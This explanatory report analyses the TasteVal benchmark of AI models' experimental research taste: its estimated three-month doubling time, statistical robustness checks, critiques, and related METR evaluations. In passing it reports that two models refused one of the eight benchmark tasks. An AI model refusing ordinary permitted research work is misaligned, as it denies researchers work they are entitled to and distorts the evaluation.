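The models' costs depend heavily on details of the software. In early tests, a small change that let the Researcher reuse text it had already processed cut its model costs by about 80% without affecting its scores. The comparison may also understate what the models could do, since they could do far more thinking before they became as expensive as the experts. Another way to spend the money would be to run the same model many times and keep the best result, but each extra run would use another 40 GPU hours, which could be wasteful when GPUs are scarce.

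METR (2026), a research organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, proposes a measure that combines spending on labor, model use and experiments. It plots the progress that people and an AI agent make against the money they spend. The agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross. For the same money, the agent makes more progress than people below that budget and less above it.

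METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $2,500. If an agent improves the program by 1.2% and then gets stuck, its expenditure horizon is $3,000, the amount people would need to spend to match it.

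The six agent runs had horizons between zero and about $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR retested their final programs and found them no faster than the starting program. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although these were small compared with what people had already spent on the problem. The human cost is very uncertain because it depends mainly on contributors' memories of their working hours.

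Opus 5.5 did much better by this standard on *TasteVal*. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending on four tasks, and the model got better results than people at lower cost on all four. The curves did not cross within the budgets they observed, so Opus 5.5 had no expenditure horizon on these tasks.

One reason for the difference is that METR tested older models. METR's agents also began with a program that people had already improved through 78 successive records, whereas each *TasteVal* task was new. METR suggests that agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so they progress quickly until those run out. On a new task, many of those improvements are still available. If that is right, the cost advantage of Opus 5.5 would be smaller on a system that other AI agents had already spent months improving.

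## How firm is the three-month doubling time?

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14.0 months before that. The evidence that growth sped up is strong, but the date of the change and the rate since then are less certain. The 95% interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. The models' final scores rose more steadily than their compute multipliers. Roughly half of the speed-up may come from how the multiplier converts scores into hours, rather than from faster progress in the scores.

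### Fitting the trend

Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If M is a model's compute multiplier and t is its release date in months, the line is

log₂ M = a + bt

A rise of 1 in log₂ M is one doubling, so b is the number of doublings per month and the doubling time is 1/b months. Jaffe and Sherburn use the date a model first became generally available as t. They fit one line to models released before 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, and another to models released on or after that date.

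The fit includes only the 17 of the 20 models in the main experiment that were at the frontier when they came out, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5. It excludes Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. A frontier model doesn't have to set a record, so GPT-5.4 is included even though its multiplier of 0.21x was lower than the 0.28x of the earlier GPT-5.2. The line therefore describes a typical leading release rather than the best result so far.

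Comparing two models gives a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-5.2 had a multiplier of 0.28x and Opus 5.5 had 2.30x, which is 8.2 times as high, or about three doublings. Opus 5.5 came out just over nine months after GPT-5.2, around 22 September 2026, when METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of the model. The doubling time between the two models was therefore about 3.1 months.

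The same check works for the earlier period. The multiplier rose from 0.03x for GPT-4 (June 2023) to 0.12x for Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which is two doublings in 29 months, or one every 14.5 months. If the multiplier had kept doubling every 14 months after GPT-5.2, Opus 5.5 would have reached only about 0.45x.

### Testing for a break

A single line fitted to all 17 models has an R² of 0.82. The earliest and latest models lie above the line and those in the middle lie below it, as they would if growth had started slowly and then sped up. Fitting two separate lines raises the R² to 0.96.

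Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom to follow the data. A Chow test checks whether the improvement is larger than the extra freedom would normally produce. It uses the ratio

F = [(E₁ − E₂) / 2] / [E₂ / (n − 4)]

where E₁ is the sum of the squared errors around one line, E₂ is the sum around two lines, and n is the number of models. The 2 is the number of extra parameters, since each line has a slope and a starting level, and the 4 is the total number of parameters in two lines.

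Fitting two lines instead of one reduces the unexplained variation from 18% to 4%. With 17 models, the F statistic is (0.14/2)/(0.04/13), or about 23. Jaffe and Sherburn report 26.5, and rounding in the R² values explains the difference.

They chose the date of the break by calculating F for every release date with at least three models on each side and keeping the date with the highest value, a procedure called a Chow scan. The highest of many F values will often be large by chance, so a standard F table would exaggerate the significance of the result. To correct for this, they created 3,000 artificial series with no break by randomly resampling the errors around the single line, then ran the same scan on each. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F as high as 26.5.

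In the artificial series, the models' errors are independent. Successive models from one company often have a lot in common, so their errors may go in the same direction, which would make false breaks more common than in the artificial series. With an F this high, the dependence would probably have to be strong to change the conclusion.

The test also fits only straight lines. A curve that bends upward gradually would produce the same pattern of errors around a single line, and it might fit the data as well as two lines. So the result is much better evidence that growth sped up than that it changed abruptly in December 2025. OpenAI's models hint at an earlier change. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a multiplier of 0.12x, and GPT-5.2 had 0.28x four months later, a doubling time of less than four months. With only two models, though, that could easily be noise.

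### How certain is the rate?

The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months comes from the same resampling of tasks and runs as the intervals for individual models. In each of the 1,000 draws, Jaffe and Sherburn also repeat the scan for a break and fit two new lines.

The break falls at the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws, GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5 in most of the rest. A later break leaves fewer models for estimating the recent rate, so the estimate is less stable. When Jaffe and Sherburn fix the break at 11 December 2025, the interval narrows to 2.3–4.8 months.

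The trend is more certain than any single model's multiplier because all the models attempted the same tasks, so their multipliers share many of the same errors.

An error that multiplies every model's score by the same factor changes how the models compare with people, but not their measured rate of improvement. Suppose a different set of eight tasks had suited AI models better and doubled every multiplier. GPT-5.2 would have scored 0.56x and Opus 5.5 4.60x, but the ratio between them would still be 8.2. On the logarithmic scale, every point would move up by 1, and the slope of the line would stay the same.

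The doubling time would also stay the same if the recruited experts happened to be more efficient than usual by the same factor on every task, because all the multipliers would fall by the same proportion.

Not all errors cancel in this way. If models improved quickly on some tasks and slowly on others, a different set of tasks would have given a different slope. The data show that growth is rapid much more clearly than they show how rapid it is. Even with the date of the break fixed, the interval allows for between 4-fold and 17-fold growth from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. Over a full year, a doubling time of 5.0 months means about 5-fold growth, and one of 1.7 months means more than 130-fold.

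The earlier doubling time is even less certain, with an interval from 6.6 to 54 months. This interval does not overlap with the one for the recent doubling time, which supports the conclusion that growth sped up. But the size of the speedup could be very different from 4.7, the ratio of the two best estimates (14.0 and 3.0 months).

### Changing the method

Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with various changes to the method, using 1,000 draws for each. The median doubling time was always between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The table shows the changes with the largest effects.

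| Change to the analysis | Median recent doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 months |
| Widening the range of multipliers over which a reference counts as reliable | 3.0 months |
| Leaving out the two newest models | 3.0 months |
| Making the two lines meet at the break | 2.5 months |

The median without any changes is 2.7 months rather than 3.0 because it comes from the resampled data, while the main estimate comes from the original data.

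Requiring the two lines to meet shortens the doubling time because the data contain a jump. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks apart, but their multipliers were 0.12x and 0.28x. Separate lines can have a gap between them at this jump. If the lines have to meet, the recent line must start lower and rise faster to reach the same level by September 2026.

Leaving out the two newest models is the most demanding of these checks, because models at the end of a period strongly influence the slope. Without them, the break was still significant in 82% of the draws, compared with at least 91% under every other change. The speed-up was therefore visible before the two newest models arrived, although they strengthen the evidence for it.

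Other changes had smaller effects. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts, without the intermediate references that link weak and strong models, the doubling time stayed within the same range. The linking procedure therefore does not seem to have created the trend.

All these checks use the same eight tasks, the same experts and the same runs. They show that the result does not depend on one particular choice in the analysis, but they can't show whether eight other tasks would give a similar doubling time.

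A separate check recalculated the trend as if every run had ended before 40 GPU hours. The recent doubling time lengthened as the budget shrank, but it stayed within the original interval for every budget of at least 10 GPU hours.

### Why final scores rose more steadily

The performance multiplier, which compares only final scores, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with a 95% interval from 8.4 to 29.8 months. Jaffe and Sherburn scanned these scores for a break in the same way. The highest F was 7.2, and 12% of artificial series with no break produced a value at least that high. Because 12% is above the usual 5% threshold, they fit a single line and describe the scores as showing no acceleration.

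That description is too strong, because a test on 17 noisy results can easily miss a real change. The highest F fell on 11 December 2025, the same date as the break in efficiency. Its value of 7.2 means that two lines leave only about half as much variation unexplained as one. A line through the six models released before GPT-5.2 gives a doubling time of roughly 28 months. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, a doubling time of 13 months. Growth in final scores may also have sped up, by a factor of about two, but the data are too noisy to confirm it.

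Efficiency sped up by more than that, and the shape of the experts' progress may explain part of the difference. If an expert scores 0.50 after 10 hours, 0.80 after 20 and 1.00 after 40, then a model that finishes at 0.50 has a compute multiplier of 0.25x, one at 0.80 has 0.5x, and one at 1.00 has 1x. Going from 0.25x to 0.5x takes a 60% higher score, but going from 0.5x to 1x takes a score only 25% higher. If final scores rose by the same percentage every month, the second doubling in efficiency would take about half as long as the first.

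A simple formula helps to estimate how much this effect could matter. It is only an illustration, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not fit such a curve to their data. Suppose that an expert's score after T hours is proportional to Tᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. A small k means that the curve is flat, so extra hours add little. A model with compute multiplier M achieves in 40 hours what the expert would achieve in 40M hours, so its performance multiplier is

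P = Mᵏ

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, P rose by a factor of 1.6 and M by a factor of 8.2, which makes k about 0.23. With that value, doubling the expert's hours raises the score by 17%, so a model that improves its final score by 17% counts as twice as efficient.

The two recent rates are then consistent. If efficiency doubles every 3.1 months, the score should double every 3.1/0.23 months, or about every 13 months, as it did. The same progress looks much slower when measured by final scores than by efficiency.

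But a curve with a constant k can't explain the break. Before December 2025, efficiency doubled every 14 months. If k had been 0.23 then, scores would have doubled only about every 60 months, much more slowly than they did. The curve must have been steeper at the lower scores of older models.

Comparing the two multipliers across models supports this. The best-fitting k is about 0.54 for the six models released before GPT-5.2 and about 0.27 for the 11 models from GPT-5.2 on. The table shows the doubling times that the formula predicts for efficiency, which are k times the doubling times of the final scores.

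| | Before GPT-5.2 | From GPT-5.2 on |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of final scores | 28 months | 13 months |
| Value of k | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Predicted doubling time of efficiency | 15 months | 3.5 months |
| Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |

If scores had kept rising at their earlier rate, the flatter curve, with k halved, would have cut the doubling time of efficiency from 14 months to about 7, which is still outside the interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The rest of the speed-up would have to come from scores rising about twice as fast as before. On this account, the two changes contributed about equally.

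These proportions are rough. The value of k for the early period depends on six models whose scores vary a lot. For instance, o1 had the same performance multiplier as GPT-4, 0.22, although its compute multiplier was more than twice as high. Real experts also don't follow a smooth curve, and each of the eight tasks has its own curve.

The check with smaller budgets provides some independent support for the explanation. Scores rise steeply early in a run, so k should be larger with a smaller budget, and a given difference in score should correspond to a smaller saving in hours. Efficiency should therefore double more slowly, while scores should double faster. In the data, the recent doubling time of efficiency does get longer as the budget shrinks, and the doubling time of final scores falls from 14.6 months for the full runs to 11.6 months with a 10-hour budget and 10.5 months with a 5-hour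 one.

The three-month figure depends on how quickly the experts' progress slows down on these tasks, although a flat curve does not make the savings in computing time any less real. On tasks where extra experiments keep improving results, the same improvement in models' scores would produce a longer doubling time. If k were 0.54 instead of 0.27, the recent doubling time would be about 7 months.

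### Gaps and inconsistencies in the data

The table lists, in order of release, the models released before the break and the first three released on or after that date. "High" was the highest thinking setting for o1, o3 and GPT-5, but not for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Thinking setting | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 0.03x | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.06x | 0.29 |
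| o1 | High | 0.07x | 0.22 |
| o3 | High | 0.08x | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | High | 0.12x | 0.53 |
| Opus 4.5 | Limit of 24,000 tokens | 0.12x | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 0.28x | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.6 | Maximum | 0.40x | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | Extra high | 0.21x | 0.60 |

Only six models cover the two and a half years before the break, while 11 cover the nine months from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. GPT-4 is the earliest by almost a year, so it could strongly affect the slope of the first line. It also used simpler supporting software, because it could not reliably use the standard tools over a long run. But leaving it out lengthens the early doubling time from 14 months to about 17, so the contrast with the recent rate does not depend on it.

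The mix of companies also changes, with five of the six early models coming from OpenAI and six of the 11 later ones from Anthropic. If Anthropic's earlier models were already better at choosing experiments than OpenAI's, the first line would understate how good the frontier was, and some of the apparent speed-up would come from adding a stronger company to the sample. Opus 4.5's results don't suggest this, since its multiplier was the same as GPT-5's, but it is only one model and had a limited thinking budget.

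The experiment included no Google models. Gemini 3 would have been especially useful because it came out in November 2025, shortly before the break. A multiplier close to GPT-5.2's would have suggested that growth sped up earlier, while one close to Opus 4.5's would have strengthened the case for a change in December.

The thinking settings are a more direct problem, because the two models next to the break could both have run with more thinking. In the study of Opus 5.0 at different levels of effort, going from medium to maximum effort raised its compute multiplier by a third. If a higher setting had done the same for GPT-5.2, its multiplier would have been 0.37x, and the doubling time from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 would have been 3.6 months instead of 3.1. The effect on the fitted line would be smaller, since ten other models also determine its slope.

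A larger thinking budget for Opus 4.5 would make the early line steeper. Even if it had doubled the model's multiplier to 0.24x, the early doubling time would only have fallen to about 11 months. Correcting both settings would therefore make the speed-up look smaller but probably not remove it.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 avoids the problem of unequal settings, because both ran at maximum effort. Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026 and had a multiplier of 0.40x. Opus 5.5 came out seven and a half months later and was 5.75 times as efficient, which is 2.5 doublings, or one every 3.0 months. Both models come from Anthropic, so the change in the mix of companies can't affect the result.

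However, a new model may think for much longer at its highest effort setting than an older model did at its highest setting. Some of the trend may therefore come from models using more computing power to think, which the compute multiplier doesn't count. This can't explain the whole trend, because Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58x even at low effort, about twice that of GPT-5.2 at high effort.

Results are also incomplete for two of the most recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data rather than failures, which would have inflated both models' scores if that task was unusually hard for models. To check, they rescored every model and the experts on the other seven tasks. The multiplier fell only from 2.30x to 2.25x for Opus 5.5 and from 1.72x to 1.68x for Fable 5.1. Rescoring avoids comparing models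 on different tasks, but it doesn't show how the two would have done on the task they refused.

Other tests also point to fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues drew that conclusion from METR's own evaluations of public models, and added that the capabilities were becoming harder to measure. These results make a recent speed-up in *TasteVal* more plausible, but they do not confirm a doubling time for taste in particular.

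Estimates of this kind can change quickly, even when they rest on a longer record. METR's time horizon measures how long a task, in human working time, AI agents can complete with a given rate of success. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, from a median of 5.5 months three months earlier (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They did so because METR had updated its measure, new models had continued the faster trend, and further analysis of the existing data also suggested a shorter doubling time. A similar revision to the *TasteVal* figure, in either direction, would not be surprising once a few more models have taken the test.

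## Does the test measure taste, and would the result hold in an AI laboratory?

Results from more models would make the growth rate more certain but would not settle whether *TasteVal* measures research taste. When the benchmark came out in October 2026, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that it measures how well models optimize a given metric. David Pfau, a machine-learning researcher, objected to its definition of taste. The evidence suggests that the benchmark measures part of research judgement, but that research in an AI laboratory also depends on choices the benchmark makes for the model.

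Jaffe and Sherburn say they measure only one component of research taste. They leave out the choice of problem, among other things, and say that a compute multiplier holds only for a particular set of tasks, compute budget, Coder and group of experts. The dispute is therefore partly about what "taste" means and partly about how much the measured component matters.

### Optimizing a metric that someone else chose

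A researcher choosing the next experiment has to estimate how well each option would turn out. In *TasteVal*, a better outcome means a better test score, and the benchmark's designers chose what the score measures. Researchers often have to choose the measure themselves. A team that wants a more honest chatbot might count how often it admits that it doesn't know something, but a chatbot that always claimed ignorance would score very well. The team could run a series of efficient experiments and end up with a worse chatbot. *TasteVal* can't show whether a model would choose a flawed measure like this one.

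The definition of taste as compute efficiency is also broad enough to include programs that few people would say have taste. An ordinary program that automatically adjusts training settings would count if it reached an expert's score in fewer GPU hours.

Still, optimizing a metric efficiently takes judgement when the budget allows few attempts. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run. If 30% of a model's proposals improve the result, 24 proposals will produce about seven improvements. If only 3% do, there is a 48% chance that none of the 24 will help. If two models with these success rates both simply kept whatever worked, the one with better proposals would finish far ahead.

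The results are consistent with this. GPT-4 proposed an average of 85 experiments per run and GPT-4o proposed 58, but their compute multipliers were only 0.03x and 0.06x. The monitor rejected about 16 of GPT-4's 85 proposals, so rejections alone don't explain its low score. Older models such as o1 often just varied the settings of their first valid submission, which is the simplest kind of metric optimization. With this approach, o1 got a multiplier of 0.07x.

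### When hill-climbing is enough

The judgement a task requires depends on how easy it is to find improvements. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same software for editing code and running experiments, so they differed only in how they searched for improvements. Each agent made three attempts at each task, with 100 experiments per attempt.

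The simplest agent, Autoresearch, changes the code and keeps each change only if the validation score improves, a method called greedy search, or hill-climbing. The most elaborate agent, The AI Scientist v2, works through four stages, explores a branching tree of ideas and keeps a journal of what it has tried. Autoresearch improved the score by an average of 0.192 and The AI Scientist v2 by 0.193, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). The other four agents did clearly worse, and one with a more sophisticated kind of tree search came last.

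Greedy search did well on tasks where small changes often helped, and it stalled on tasks where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with greedy search and explores several branches only when it stops improving. It beat all six other agents, but they designed it after seeing the pattern, so its success is only initial support for their explanation.

Many of the tasks in *TasteVal* may suit hill-climbing, since its tasks are designed to leave room for small improvements. If so, a model can do well without much long-term planning. But it still needs good ideas for what to change next. *FML-bench* doesn't show how much the quality of those ideas matters, because every agent got its ideas from GPT-5.4.

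A control experiment could separate the two. An older model would propose one change at a time to the same Coder, and a fixed rule would keep the changes that worked. If this combination performed nearly as well as Opus 5.5, Hadfield-Menell's objection would be much stronger. The naive baseline in *TasteVal* can't serve as this control because it is a weak solution, not a weak method of searching for one.

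### Did the models have new ideas?

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the submissions were, using four labels. The table shows how often each label applied to the experts' official submissions.

| Label | Meaning | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe or standard approach, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way, using each one essentially as published | 72% |
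| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | 8% |
| Invented | Includes a structural component that does not exist in the literature | 0% |

For the models, they labeled 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, split equally among each model's weaker, middling and stronger runs. None counted as invented. Because official submissions might leave out original ideas that failed, they also labeled about 1,600 experiments from the top tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, and found no inventions there either.

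Better runs involved more than adjusting settings. Tuned submissions were the majority in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5x, while composed submissions were the majority in every group above that. Among models released before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified submission in 30. The improvement in *TasteVal* scores therefore came partly from choosing and combining known methods more skillfully, which many researchers would consider taste.

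Fable 5.0 labeled the submissions, with up to 100 steps to search the literature for each one. Missing relevant papers would have made some submissions look more original than they were, so a shallow search can't explain why it labeled none as inventions. But it would also have labeled none as inventions if it counted even loosely similar earlier work as a precedent.

The experts' result is weaker evidence than the models' because there were only 24 expert runs. If the submissions are independent, finding no inventions among the models' 540 means that their true rate is probably below 0.6%, whereas the experts' true rate could be as high as 12%. Experts could therefore still invent things much more often than models do. The comparison does show that neither needed to invent anything to do well on these tasks within 40 GPU hours.

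Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress so far has come from "shallow and moderate optimization" and may slow if further gains require new ideas. This limitation matters less if Anthropic is right that most progress in AI research is incremental, because skill at combining known methods then covers much of what a laboratory needs. If progress instead depends on occasional new ideas, *TasteVal* reveals little about how quickly models could speed it up.

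### Hiding the score

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the objection most directly by withholding the metric on four tasks. They told the Researcher that its submission would be scored, but not how, and gave it no access to the validation data, validation scores or scoring program. Two models made six attempts at each task.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden | Share of the original multiplier (95% interval) |
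|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12x | 0.54x | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14x | 0.057x | 40% (13–110%) |

Both models became roughly half as efficient, but neither drop is statistically significant because both intervals include 100%, which means no change. With only four tasks, the true loss could be small or as large as 80%.

The comparison with experts is also uneven because the experts could see their validation scores and the models could not. The lower multipliers therefore understate how well the models would compare with experts under the same conditions. If hiding the score also made experts half as efficient, Opus 5.0 would be about level with them again. Having a few experts attempt the hidden-score tasks would be one of the most useful additions to the benchmark.

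Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when both could see the score, and about nine times as efficient when neither could. So there is no sign that newer models improved only because they were better at using visible scores. But both figures have wide intervals, so a substantial difference could have gone undetected.

When the score was missing, both models built their own tests in almost every run, but in different ways. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden test data looked like and found public datasets that resembled it. Deciding what to measure is part of research taste, and the newer model did this more thoughtfully.

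Real research can be less well defined than these tasks, because there is no hidden score for the researcher to guess. In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5, another model from Anthropic. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. This comes from a single task, and stronger models have come out since. It is still an example of the weakness that Hadfield-Menell's objection suggests *TasteVal* would miss, which is that a model that is very good at reaching a goal may be worse at choosing one.

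### How the models' habits differ from the experts'

The best experts were more careful than the models about random variation. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the experts with the strongest runs used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance. They later ignored any improvement from a single experiment that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start.

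Skipping this step makes it easy to mistake noise for improvement. Suppose repeated runs of the same design have scores with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014. A change that has no effect will appear to improve the score by 0.01 or more about a quarter of the time.

Yet Fable 5.1 had a higher compute multiplier than the experts, although the difference could be due to chance. One reason may be that *TasteVal* does not penalize this kind of mistake heavily. Keeping a useless change usually does little harm to the final product, and repeating an experiment uses GPU hours that could go to testing a new idea. The scoring is also designed to have little noise. The strongest models' mistakes about individual experiments did not lead to poor final choices. These models usually chose a final submission close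 to the best they had produced, and its validation score was a good guide to its test score.

A false conclusion can do more harm in a laboratory than in the test. If one team wrongly reports that a change helps, other teams may build on it or include it in a much larger training run. Jaffe and Sherburn include drawing the right conclusions in their definition of experimental taste, but in their scoring a correct conclusion counts only when it leads to a better product, so a model that understands why its method works gets the same score as one that found the same method by luck.

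Experts also canceled 11% of the experiments they proposed. Fable 5.1 canceled 3%, usually because of a programming error rather than because the idea looked unpromising. Opus 5.5 canceled 7%, and GPT-6 Astra canceled less than 1%.

These habits can change. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while experiments ran canceled 15% of its experiments, compared with 6% for ordinary Opus 5.0. More thinking time seems to have made it more willing to abandon ideas early, as a careful researcher might. The comparison between people and models is based partly on a selective reading of records, which compared the strongest human runs with those of one model. It shows that a model can match experts' scores without working as they do, but not how common each habit is.

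### From one GPU to a laboratory

Every *TasteVal* task runs on one GPU, and scoring a submission typically takes less than ten minutes. The most important results at the largest AI companies can take far longer. METR points out that it may be impossible to tell how well a new training method works on a leading model until the company has spent millions of dollars on computing. Researchers therefore try the method on small models first and have to judge whether the result will hold at a larger scale. *TasteVal* scores only the small model, so it does not test that judgement.

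Some discoveries from small experiments also work on large models. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, began as an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun and has since been widely adopted by other developers. Skill with small experiments can therefore be valuable to companies that train large models. But Muon is little evidence of how often such results transfer, because successes like it attract more attention than methods that worked on small models and failed on large ones.

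Jaffe and Sherburn used a 16-item checklist from METR to estimate how close their tasks come to the messiness of real work. Their tasks averaged 7.5, about twice the 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. But Jaffe and Sherburn did the scoring themselves, and they acknowledge that the missing items are among the most important for leading research. For example, none of the tasks requires coordinating with other agents, and all of them provide a clear measure of progress. The score counts every item equally, so it doesn't reflect how much these gaps matter.

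Jaffe and Sherburn think models' efficiency probably grows faster when the models can run many experiments in parallel. The true doubling time would then be shorter than three months, but Jaffe and Sherburn have no data on this.

Choosing a problem is harder to study, and it can matter as much as everything the benchmark measures. If a model runs experiments twice as efficiently as a researcher but picks projects half as valuable, the laboratory gains nothing. Jaffe and Sherburn say their results would overstate progress in research taste if models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments.

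Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste, so deliberate training might speed up progress. Tasks with fast, automatic scores are the easiest to train on. A developer who trained on them could quickly raise a model's *TasteVal* score without making the model any better at choosing problems.

### Low branches and high branches

METR's idea that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement comes from its "apple-picking" model, in which people can pick apples from every branch of a tree but agents can reach only the lower ones.

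Under this model, agents should outperform people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. Their performance relative to people should also get worse as other agents work on the same problem, because fewer low apples remain. The amount of work people have already done should not affect this relative performance, since people pick from high and low branches alike and leave a similar mix behind.

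On this account, *TasteVal* tests agents under favorable conditions, because its tasks were new and its runs were short. The predicted decline on larger budgets did not appear within 40 GPU hours, but a proper test would require much longer runs.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides some evidence from longer runs. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest devoted to optimizers such as Muon. Lower scores are better. The starting program scores 3,290 and the human record is 2,600. Progress is the share of this gap that a model closes, so a score of 2,945 would count as 50%.

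The table shows the best run of six models, with their *TasteVal* multipliers for comparison. The 24-hour figures come from the same runs.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run | Compute multiplier in *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days | Not tested |
| Opus 5.0 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days | 1.29x |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days | 0.45x |
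| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days | 0.84x |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days | 0.59x |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days | 0.47x |

No model reached the human record. Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap on its first day and took more than a week to close another 41%. Its progress slowed sharply but did not stop, so the results don't show a limit on what agents can achieve. People also find it harder to make progress as a program improves, and the published comparison has no matching curve for human effort.

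The number of experiments doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments in its best run and Fable 5 ran 811, but Fable 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap. So even when the metric is fixed, some models get much more out of each experiment than others. Part of the difference may come from better coding, because each model wrote its own programs. The agent program also matters, since Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap with one and 46% with another.

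The contest and *TasteVal* agree only roughly. Opus 5.0 did best among the five models that both tested, and GPT-5.5 was near the bottom in both. However, Kimi K3 had the lowest *TasteVal* multiplier of the five but came second in the contest. The runs differ in length, which is one reason to be careful with the final ranking. The contest is also public, so models may have seen earlier solutions in their training data.

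METR uses another version of the contest, Budget NanoGPT, to evaluate new models before release. It was one of five tasks in METR's September evaluation of whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. Another task used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated, a kind of reasoning that has no automatic score. The choice of tasks reflects the same concern as the objection to *TasteVal*, that good results on a measurable problem may not extend to problems that are harder to measure.

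METR (2026) drew that distinction for Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model. Relying mainly on Budget NanoGPT and information from Anthropic, it judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it.

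### Does research go faster with better models?

A laboratory benefits from a model's taste only if the model makes the lab's researchers more productive or takes over some of their decisions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much a better model helps people who work with it. METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

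Fable 5.1, a close relative of Fable 5, was 4.3 times as compute-efficient as Opus 4.6 in *TasteVal* (1.72x against 0.40x). METR measured hours of human work, whereas *TasteVal* measured GPU hours. Still, the smaller difference in METR's study makes sense, because a person working with Opus 4.6 can reject its bad ideas and supply better ones, so the model's weaker taste matters less. METR's study was a pilot with a single task, which again had a clear goal that someone else had chosen.

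The broadest evidence comes from inside Anthropic. AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an outside assessment by METR. According to a narrower description in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that models' capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast. That leaves open whether the models were improving as quickly at choosing problems or handling vague goals.

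Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

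A twofold increase is much smaller than the growth in *TasteVal*, where the multiplier rose about 19-fold between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but most of that growth took place below the experts' level. When the best models had a multiplier of 0.12x, a laboratory would have left the choice of experiments to its researchers, who were about eight times as efficient. Raising the models' multiplier from 0.12x to 1x might save researchers' time, but only the increase from 1x to 2.30x could make experiments more productive, and only where models chose them.

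So the assessment neither confirms nor contradicts *TasteVal*. Faster coding, more computing power and better ideas from people could all help to double the pace of development. OpenAI's account of its own research suggests that people's ideas still matter, since people continued to set the priorities.

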